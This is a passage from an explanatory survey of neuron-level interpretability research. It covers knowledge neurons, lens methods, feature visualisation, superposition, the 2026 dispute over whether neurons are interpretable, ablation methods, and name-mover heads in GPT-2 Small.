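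Niu and colleagues also checked how often the answers themselves changed, not just their probabilities. Suppressing the number neurons lowered BERT's accuracy from 100% to 94.8% on the original sentences and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related sets. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues on two larger models, in which edits based on knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons influence the output, but in most cases the rest of the network was enough to preserve the answer.

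### One fact in several phrasings

The figure of about four neurons per fact in BERT is largely a result of how the threshold was set. Dai and colleagues moved the 70% threshold up or down for each relation until the average number of neurons fell between two and five. Niu and colleagues followed the same rule and found that, at 70%, some relations averaged fewer than one neuron per fact and another averaged more than ten. After adjustment, the thresholds for the six relations they list were between 51.5% and 81.4% on average. At the lower end, a neuron could count as holding a fact even if it was not identified for nearly half of the prompts asking for that fact.

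In a 2024 paper, *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?*, Yuheng Chen and colleagues found different neurons for different phrasings of the same fact. If so, the neurons depend at least partly on how the question is worded. The filter tends to hide this because it discards neurons that the phrasings do not share. The discarded neurons could be noise from grammar and vocabulary, as Dai and colleagues assumed, but they could equally be part of how the network recalls the fact when asked in that particular way. Attribution scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

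### Zeroing the top neurons in GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) is a more direct challenge. It applies the method to the last of the 12 MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, a model that predicts each token from the text before it. Earlier analysis had identified 27 of that layer's 3,072 neurons, some of which push the output towards common function words such as "the" and "and". Balogh regards these 27 as routing neurons that help determine how the layer treats a token but hold no facts.

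For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh selected the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores. On average, 7.3 of them came from the group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 on at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". When Balogh set the top 20 to zero, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points, whereas removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. Balogh calls the neurons "highway signs, not warehouses" and argues that the fact reaches the last layer through attention and that the neurons interfere with it.

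In a further test on 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the layer's other neurons, starting with the strongest, to see whether the right answer would emerge. The right answer reached the top ten on 18 prompts, mostly ones whose wording left few options, such as "300,000 km per", where the answer is "second". On the prompt about France, the right answer, "Paris", ranked 6,092nd.

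The rise of 8.0 points is odd because a positive score means that removing the neuron lowers the right answer's probability. Removing the 20 top-scoring neurons could raise that probability if some of them had negative scores, as would happen if the ranking went by size and ignored the sign, or if the neurons interact so strongly that their separate effects do not predict their joint effect. An implementation that raises a whole layer at once could also break the link between a neuron's score and the effect of removing it. If the ranking ignored signs, the experiment is a poor test of Dai's neurons, because Dai and colleagues kept only neurons with positive scores. If the neurons interact, the problem is with scoring them one at a time, and it would affect BERT as well.

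On average, 12.7 of the neurons in each top 20 lie outside the routing group, and these may differ from fact to fact. Because Balogh zeroed all 20 together, a large gain from removing the function-word neurons could hide a loss from removing the rest.

The study covers the last layer of one small model, with 20 prompts for the attribution test. That layer is perhaps the least likely place to find a model retrieving a fact, since the answer has usually formed by then. Balogh accepts earlier findings that MLP layers in the middle of a model promote right answers, and found no comparable routing group in any other layer of GPT-2 Small. The overlap also differs from the result in BERT, where facts of different relations shared almost no neurons. Balogh leaves open whether Dai's neurons in BERT store anything. The experiment does establish that a neuron can have a high attribution score without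 any special connection to the fact, so a high score alone doesn't show that the neuron stores it.

### Reading what a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap defended the study of single neurons on different grounds. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In the notation above, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector v_i to the stream, so describing v_i describes much of what the neuron does.

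The *logit lens* describes v_i by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each token. This assumes that a middle layer represents concepts along the same directions as the last layer. However, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the layers in between can rotate, amplify and mix the information before it reaches the output.

The *J-lens*, or Jacobian lens, allows for that. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, here those of each number in the final stream with respect to each number in an earlier one. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the J-lens uses an average Jacobian for each layer, estimated once on web text. If J is that average for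 the neuron's layer and U is the output matrix, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

token scores ≈ U J v_i

and the tokens with the highest scores describe what the neuron adds.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the output matrix maps the first to "Rome" and the second to "Paris". A neuron in an early layer adds (1, 0), and a later layer moves the first number into the second position. The logit lens gives "Rome" for this neuron, while the J-lens gives "Paris", which is the neuron's actual effect on the answer.

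Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the token "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John, but the neuron's output explains both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

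Shone and Dunlap's result on facts is less favourable to Dai's picture. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so they call facts distributed. They also call facts readable, because the neurons involved generally represented related concepts and the model recalled each fact through several interpretable paths. This fits the earlier numbers quite well, since changing a few neurons can cut an answer's probability by a third without changing the answer if other neurons also support it.

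The "John" neuron also shows that a single neuron may hold less than a whole fact. It cannot contain the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel, because it has the same effect when the prompt is about a piece of software. At most it contains the name, and something earlier in the network has to activate it at the right time. It may only repeat a name that an earlier layer already added to the residual stream. The J-lens cannot distinguish retrieval from repetition, because both add the same vector. It also relies on an average over many texts, so its reading of a neuron may be wrong for an unusual prompt.

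In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on practical tasks. The neurons they selected mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at picking out harmful text, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering models, the neurons roughly matched trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model can therefore stop giving an answer while retaining the information, so its failure to answer after an intervention is weak evidence that the intervention removed the fact.

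Their reply is part of a wider dispute about whether neurons are interpretable at all. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse and easy to describe, while *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the number of neurons needed per token grows from about 14,000 to 286,000 across the Gemma 3 models.

### Influence or storage

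A high attribution score shows that a neuron influences the answer, but it doesn't show that the neuron stores the fact. In the toy network with three hidden units, zeroing could not distinguish h1, which carried the input, from h3, which was always 1. Dai's formula estimates the effect of zeroing, so it has the same weakness. A neuron that BERT needs for any sensible answer can score highly on "The capital of Ireland is ___" even if it stores nothing about Ireland.

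The baseline of zero is part of the problem. If the integration path started instead from the neuron's activation on "The capital of France is ___", a neuron with the same activation for every country would score zero. A high score would then at least show that the neuron carries information about which country the prompt names.

A knowledge neuron might still only be passing on what an earlier layer had retrieved. To say that it stores a fact is a claim about weights, and the closest test of that here is Dai's erasure experiment. Zeroing 20 value vectors damaged BERT's handling of one relation and left most others nearly intact. This is fair evidence that BERT's handling of a relation such as place of birth depends on those weights. The evidence does not extend to single facts, and the small edits aimed at those mostly failed.

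## Reading neurons from what activates them

Feature visualisation starts from a neuron and looks for the inputs that activate it most, whereas the search for knowledge neurons started from an answer and looked for the neurons that affected it. A person, or nowadays often a language model, then tries to identify what those inputs have in common and gives the neuron a label such as "dog faces" or "Colorado". The label is a claim about what the neuron encodes, and may be a poor guide to what the neuron does to the output. This difference is important in a dispute that began in October 2026 over whether single neurons in language models are understandable.

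### Real examples and optimised inputs

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of images or texts, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the examples that activate it most. These examples may not show which feature the neuron responds to, because features can occur together in the collection. If the top images all show juncos on branches, the neuron may respond to the bird, the branch or the combination.

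Optimised inputs are meant to separate these. The researcher keeps the weights fixed, starts from random noise and changes the pixels to solve

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each step moves the pixels a little along the gradient of the bracket. Simonyan and colleagues did this for whole classes in the same 2013 paper that introduced gradient saliency maps, with the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty.

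For a linear neuron, a(x) = w · x, and with the penalty λ‖x‖² the gradient is w − 2λx. It is zero at x* = w/(2λ), so the optimised image is a picture of the neuron's weights. A neuron deep in a network has no such formula, and the resulting image depends on the starting noise and the penalty.

Optimising an image only to activate a neuron usually produces a high-frequency pattern that activates it strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual remedies. One can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. One can also restrict the search to images that a model of real photographs considers likely. Each remedy makes the image easier to recognise but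 also adds something to it that did not come from the neuron.

The pictures can still reveal what a network has learned. In 2015, Google researchers optimised images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, apparently because the training photos often showed somebody lifting one. The method is less suited to text because tokens cannot be changed in small steps, so researchers studying language models have relied mostly on real examples.

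Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human label with a score. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts, such as lamp, grass or red. In a convolutional network, "neuron" usually means one filter. For each filter, they set a threshold that the activations in its grid exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. If M is the set of pixels above the threshold, over all the images, and L is the set of pixels marked with a concept, then

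score = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

They called the filter a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since M and L need to share only about 8% of their pixels if they are the same size.

"Network Dissection" also reports an experiment that replaced the filters in one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random mixtures of those filters. The mixtures held exactly the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. So single filters in that layer matched human concepts far better than arbitrary directions did. This is good evidence that neurons are a sensible unit to study in such a network, though it doesn't account for the many filters that matched no concept on the list.

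### Cat faces and car fronts

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) went through InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, neuron by neuron. They found many neurons with a clear subject, such as curves at a particular angle or dog heads. But one neuron in a late layer responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and it did more than any other to discourage reading neurons from what activates them. The researchers rejected the idea that cats and cars might share some visual feature, because the optimised images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bonnets as separate things. They called neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things *polysemantic*.

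*Zoom In* also described a neuron that detected cars and passed its signal to a group of neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers suggested that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, to be read out later. They called this *superposition*.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to study fully and found that polysemantic neurons appeared when the networks stored additional sparse features (those absent from most inputs).

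For example, two numbers can store three features, A, B and C. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. The stored pair is the sum of the directions of the features present in the input. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's direction, with negative results replaced by zero.

| Features present | Stored pair | Readout of A | Readout of B | Readout of C |
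|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readout is perfect when only one feature is present and weaker when two are. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, a given pair appears together in only one input in 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with very little error. But someone who looked only at the first number would see it respond to all three features, even if they were unrelated.

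A neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own dimension. For example, if two neurons represent features A and B with activations A + B and A − B, each neuron responds to both features, but adding the activations gives 2A and subtracting them gives 2B. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is a proposed explanation for it. It also reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation.

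Many researchers concluded that a network's activations have to be separated into components before anyone can interpret them. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express the activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers then label these directions instead of neurons.

### Can people use the pictures?

An image can look meaningful without helping people predict how a neuron will behave. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could make such predictions. Participants saw reference images for a filter in InceptionV1, either images optimised to activate it or natural images that activated it strongly. They then saw two new photographs and picked the one they thought activated the filter strongly. They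 were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with the natural images.

Both kinds of picture are therefore informative. But the task was about as easy as it could be, because people chose between photographs from the two ends of the filter's range. In a follow-up, Roland Zimmermann and several of the same researchers covered one patch or another of a photo and asked participants which patch mattered more to the activation. Accuracy was about 60% without reference images and a little under 70% with optimised images. Natural examples helped about as much. People could recognise the kind of image that activates a filter and still have a fairly poor idea of what in the image causes the activation.

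Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that optimised images can be entirely misleading. They gave a trained network a small circuit that distinguished natural photographs from the images produced during optimisation. The circuit left a chosen neuron's response to photographs unchanged but replaced its signal on optimised images, so that the optimisation produced whatever picture the researchers had selected. The network still classified photographs normally.

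Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like that, so their result on an unaltered network is more worrying. They compared the activations that different images produced at each layer of InceptionV1. Two photographs of the same class tended to produce similar activations. But through much of the network, the activations from an image optimised for that class were no more similar to those from the photographs than activations from photographs of other classes were. The optimised image still produced a high activation at the end, but the earlier layers processed it differently. Someone who uses an optimised dog to learn how the network handles real dogs is therefore studying a computation that real dogs may never cause.

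Natural examples avoid this problem but depend on the dataset they come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took one neuron from BERT's final layer and listed the sentences that activated it most in each of several datasets, including Wikipedia text and books. Each list seemed to have a clear theme, but the themes differed between datasets. Anyone who had used only one dataset would have confidently given the neuron a label that was wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

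They traced this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from one dataset occupy a limited region, so those furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and resemble each other. Random directions also gave coherent lists of sentences. However, the neuron in question was one coordinate of the vector that BERT produces for each token, not a neuron inside an MLP layer, where the non-linear function gives more reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. The result is a strong reason to check a neuron's label on other data, but a weaker reason to give up on interpreting MLP neurons.

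### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata, who helped describe the cat-and-car neuron, later changed his mind about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he presents as a working hypothesis, he argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable.

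According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now holds that the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of shared feature on the basis of the optimised images. The two readings came from overlapping groups of people, which illustrates how differently such images can be interpreted.

Cammarata also withdraws the example of a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be stored across dog neurons. If the network had stored the feature there, some later neuron should extract it from their combined activity, and he reports that none does. He says he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

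His most interesting evidence comes from retraining. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. With later improvements in architecture, but the same model size and training data, he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. This counts against superposition as an explanation for that layer, because the number of neurons did not change, so any shortage of them should have remained. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for many specific kinds. Under superposition, we would expect small networks to combine unrelated things in one neuron. Still, whether a neuron is "easy to interpret" is judged largely by what activates it, and Geirhos and Bolukbasi showed how such judgements go wrong.

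Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation* in place of superposition. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to something related, and then to something related to that. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

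In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first goes through the non-linear function, so it can be large and positive or large and negative. The neuron's output vector is added to the residual stream when the activation is positive and subtracted when it is negative. Each sign is called a *pole* and may have its own job. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

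These numbers cannot be compared directly with the 1.7% for GPT-2 because the models, tools and standards differ. The standards differ because an explanation can name a neuron's main job correctly and still miss most of the variance in its activation. Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job depends on how far down the ranking one goes and how broadly one defines a job. He offers the percentage as a rough guide and warns against treating it as precise.

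Researchers were divided over the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that one called it the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the state of the field. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

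If the neuron does respond to a V shape, that would explain why training put cats and cars on one neuron. But a high activation still would not show that the network had recognised a cat, because it could also be a response to a car. For locating where "cat" is encoded, an intelligible mixture therefore has the same defect as an arbitrary one, though it gives a better chance of guessing which other neurons to look at.

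### Measurements on one Qwen model

The companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues including Cammarata, replaces the audit with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

In one experiment, researchers kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.00, for example, an increase of that size, to 2.058, would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The weaker activations therefore contribute something, but fairly little for their number. This means that looking only at the top of a neuron's range, as visualisations usually do, covers most of what the neuron contributes.

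They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons responded, and grouped the activations by the computation they belonged to. Most neurons had a single group, or one whose effects were much larger than those of the others. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that occasionally represented tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

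Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions. A judge model that saw only the description could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Using the description, a model could write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When the neuron was switched off, a model that predicted its strong activations token by token could undo 73% of the damage that was recoverable in the test.

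### Replies from other researchers

In late November, inneratom-ai showed that the measured sparsity of the neurons depends on how they are counted. The Goodfire test excluded one expert that is active for every token. Including that expert in the same procedure raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

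The same study applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. As models grew, the share of neurons they needed fell, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold. Over narrower ranges of size, it rose sixfold in Qwen3, a little over twofold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite.

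The rise makes it harder to follow a whole computation by reading neurons. It is weaker evidence against Cammarata's main claim, since a large model might use more neurons per token because each has a narrower job, as he reports for his vision models. The study did not label any neurons, so it did not test this explanation. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next.

In the same paper, expert neurons looked unusually selective, but a router had already sorted the tokens they were measured on. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method sorted the tokens instead. A neuron that receives only legal text will have legal text at the top of its ranking, whatever it computes. It is unknown whether this affects the model Tigges and colleagues studied, because routing there depends much less on the token itself.

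*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also addresses the choice of text. Testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results rest on, and proposes trying gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can only have learnt from the prompt. The post also suggests a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation of the neurons should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Bolukbasi's lists are a good reason to take the choice of text seriously. A label that holds for web text may fail on the unusual inputs that people most want interpretability for.

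Some researchers doubt that there is superposition in neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 36,864 MLP neurons all write to a stream of only 768 numbers, or 48 neurons for each number.

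Her remaining argument is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. This argument depends on the reliability of VPD, which might miss components and also comes from Goodfire. Her view also has to explain how a model can know more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, which is used for two unrelated facts, suggests one explanation, since a neuron that supplies part of many facts does not need to be reserved for any of them.

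In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (August 2026) still assume the older view, that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. They also describe a difficulty that would remain even if every neuron had one clear function. Neurons communicate through the narrow residual stream, where their directions overlap, so the weights can imply a strong connection between two neurons that are never active together, and a person reading the weights would see a circuit that the model does not use.

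Earlier evidence from outside Goodfire gives some support for using neurons. Arora and colleagues found in January that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. If that holds widely, much of the practical reason for training a second network disappears, whichever theory of polysemantic neurons is right. But sparsity only limits how many neurons one has to examine, without making any of them easier to describe.

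### From activating inputs to effects

In the toy network, h2 had the same activations as h1 but no effect on the output. Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron therefore doesn't show whether anything later in the network responds to that neuron.

Even when a neuron affects the output, the inputs that activate it may suggest the wrong function. For example, Cammarata's tool assigned the Titanic neuron some seemingly unrelated functions, but inspection showed that the neuron was often active because the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before the neuron's activation.

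The 95% accuracy in detecting which texts activate a neuron is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison was with random text. In one published description, the neuron responds to the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth and inequality. Almost no random text contains that, so a judge given the cruder description "inequality" would probably do nearly as well. A harder test would use near misses, such as "the 1%" in a text about milk, or a text about wealth inequality without the phrase. Borowski and colleagues gave people a similar task with images. Accuracy was also above 90%, but it fell sharply when people had to identify what in the image mattered.

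Writing new text to activate the neuron is a better test of a description, since text based on a wrong description would be unlikely to activate the neuron more strongly than any earlier text. But as with optimised images, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may not be typical of the inputs it usually responds to.

Simulation comes closest to the output. If L_off is the loss with the neuron switched off, L_sim the loss with the predicted activations put in its place, and L_best the lowest loss that the test could restore, then

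share recovered = (L_off − L_sim) / (L_off − L_best)

Suppose switching a neuron off raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and predicting its activations perfectly would undo the whole increase. Recovering 73% of the increase would bring the loss down to about 2.003. This test penalizes errors more where the neuron matters to the next token, which neither detection nor a list of top examples can do. A description of h2 could recover nothing in this test, because switching h2 off does not raise the loss.

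However, the simulation does not test what the description says about the neuron's effect, because the model predicts only the activation, and the network's own weights turn that number into a change in the output. A description that got the activating inputs right but the neuron's effect completely wrong would score just as high. So 73% is good evidence that these descriptions capture when the neurons matter, within the range of strong activations. To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers have to look at its output vector, or change its activation and see which answers change.

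## Removing neurons and attention heads

Switching a unit off is the simplest way to change its activation, but the resulting change in output can be hard to interpret. In image classifiers, removing a neuron that responds to one class often has almost no effect on overall accuracy. When researchers removed the attention heads that produce the answer in a language model, the model still gave nearly the same answer because other heads compensated.

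### What replaces the activation

A researcher who removes a unit has to replace its output with some other value, because the next layer still takes that output as input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements. *Zero ablation* uses zero, and *mean ablation* uses the unit's average over many inputs. *Resample ablation* uses the unit's activation on another input chosen at random. *Counterfactual ablation* uses its activation on a matched input that differs only in what the task depends on, such as the names in a sentence. The paper also introduces *optimal ablation*, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the network's output closest to normal.

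Suppose a unit's activation is 9 on half the inputs and 11 on the other half, the output equals the activation, and we measure damage by squared error.

| Method | Value supplied | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 at random | 2 |
| Counterfactual | 11 for 9, and 9 for 11 | 4 |
| Optimal | 10 | 1 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the same information, the value the unit had on the current input. Li and Janson call the damage from this loss *deletion*. The rest of the damage comes from *spoofing*, where the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. They may then process the input as if it were a different one, or enter a state that never occurred in training.

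Replacing a unit with its mean can also distort the output of later layers. Suppose a unit is −1 or 1 equally often, and the next layer outputs its absolute value, which is always 1. Replacing the unit with its mean of 0 changes that output to 0, while replacing it with 1 leaves the output unchanged. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Its measured effect is never larger than that of any other method whose replacement ignores the input, because random replacements cannot do better on average than the best single value.

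Li and Janson tried these methods on GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion task described below. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zeroing, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. By their argument, most of what the older methods measured was spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

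Optimal ablation can make an important unit look dispensable because it fits its constant to the task. For example, if nine in ten prompts had the same answer, the best constant might supply that answer.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

Anyone who has seen a neuron that responds only to dogs would expect the network to need it for recognising dogs. The *class selectivity index* makes this testable. If a_k is a neuron's average activation on images of class k, and a_other its average on all other images, then

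selectivity for k = (a_k − a_other) / (a_k + a_other)

A neuron whose activation averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5 for dogs. Its overall selectivity is its highest score for any class. If activations are never negative, selectivity ranges from 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class to 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) removed neurons from networks trained on handwritten digits and on two sets of photographs. Selective neurons were no more important than the others. In the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, selectivity and importance were negatively correlated (−0.428). Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity was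 a poor guide to importance and might even harm performance. This is a problem for feature visualisation, which tends to draw attention to selective neurons.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage to each class separately and got a different result. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points, which is hard to notice in overall accuracy. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

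Zhou and colleagues removed the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer one at a time, and more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 percentage points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some class will always do badly by chance. But the youth hostel result represents about 46 of the class's 200 test images, and the classes that lost the most accuracy were ones where beds matter. Removing the five filters most important to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random filters made almost no difference.

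Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective filters did less damage to overall accuracy. They also found that it did more damage to the worst-affected class, so the two studies are compatible. The strength of the second relationship is less clear. A review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class. Some highly selective neurons were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

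Removing a selective neuron can also help the other classes. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) examined 597 fairly selective neurons in AlexNet whose removal improved overall performance. Removing one of these neurons still typically reduced performance very slightly on the class it responded to.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau and colleagues use the filters that matter to a class to describe how the network recognises it. For example, a network that relies on its bed filter for bedrooms recognises them partly by their beds. Bau and colleagues note that this approach depends on training having produced interpretable filters.

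Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Networks trained to be more selective became less accurate, while making them less selective did little harm and sometimes helped. In follow-up work, greater selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, and less selectivity made them more robust to natural distortions of the image. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity did matter in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

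These results show that a network can learn to work without selective neurons. But training against selectivity produces a different network, so an ordinary network may still use the selective neurons it has.

The neurons that a linear probe weights most may also matter little to the network. A probe that predicts the class from a layer's activations tends to give selective neurons the most weight, but when *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) removed such neurons from four image classifiers, performance fell only slightly, and only in some cases. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. This makes sense because the selectivity index ignores scale. A neuron that averages 9 on its class and 1 elsewhere has the same index, 0.8, as one that averages 0.9 and 0.1. If both have the same outgoing weights, zeroing the first removes ten times as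 much from the next layer's input.

The same mismatch appears in language models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the 768 coordinates of a multilingual BERT's word vectors by how much they revealed about grammatical properties such as number and tense, then altered the top-ranked ones. Ranking coordinates by the difference in their average activations, for example between singular and plural words, was better at finding those the model used than ranking them with probes.

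### The heads that complete a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of examples.

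The explanation involves 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of three *name mover heads* away from "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* also attend to names but lower the scores of those names.

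Wang and colleagues switched a head off by replacing its output with its average activation on sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name had occurred twice. They had found that setting the output to zero (zero ablation) gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output as a constant.

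When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had begun writing the right name. The researchers labelled the eight with the most direct influence *backup name mover heads*. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers. The other four were more varied, and one mostly copied the wrong name.

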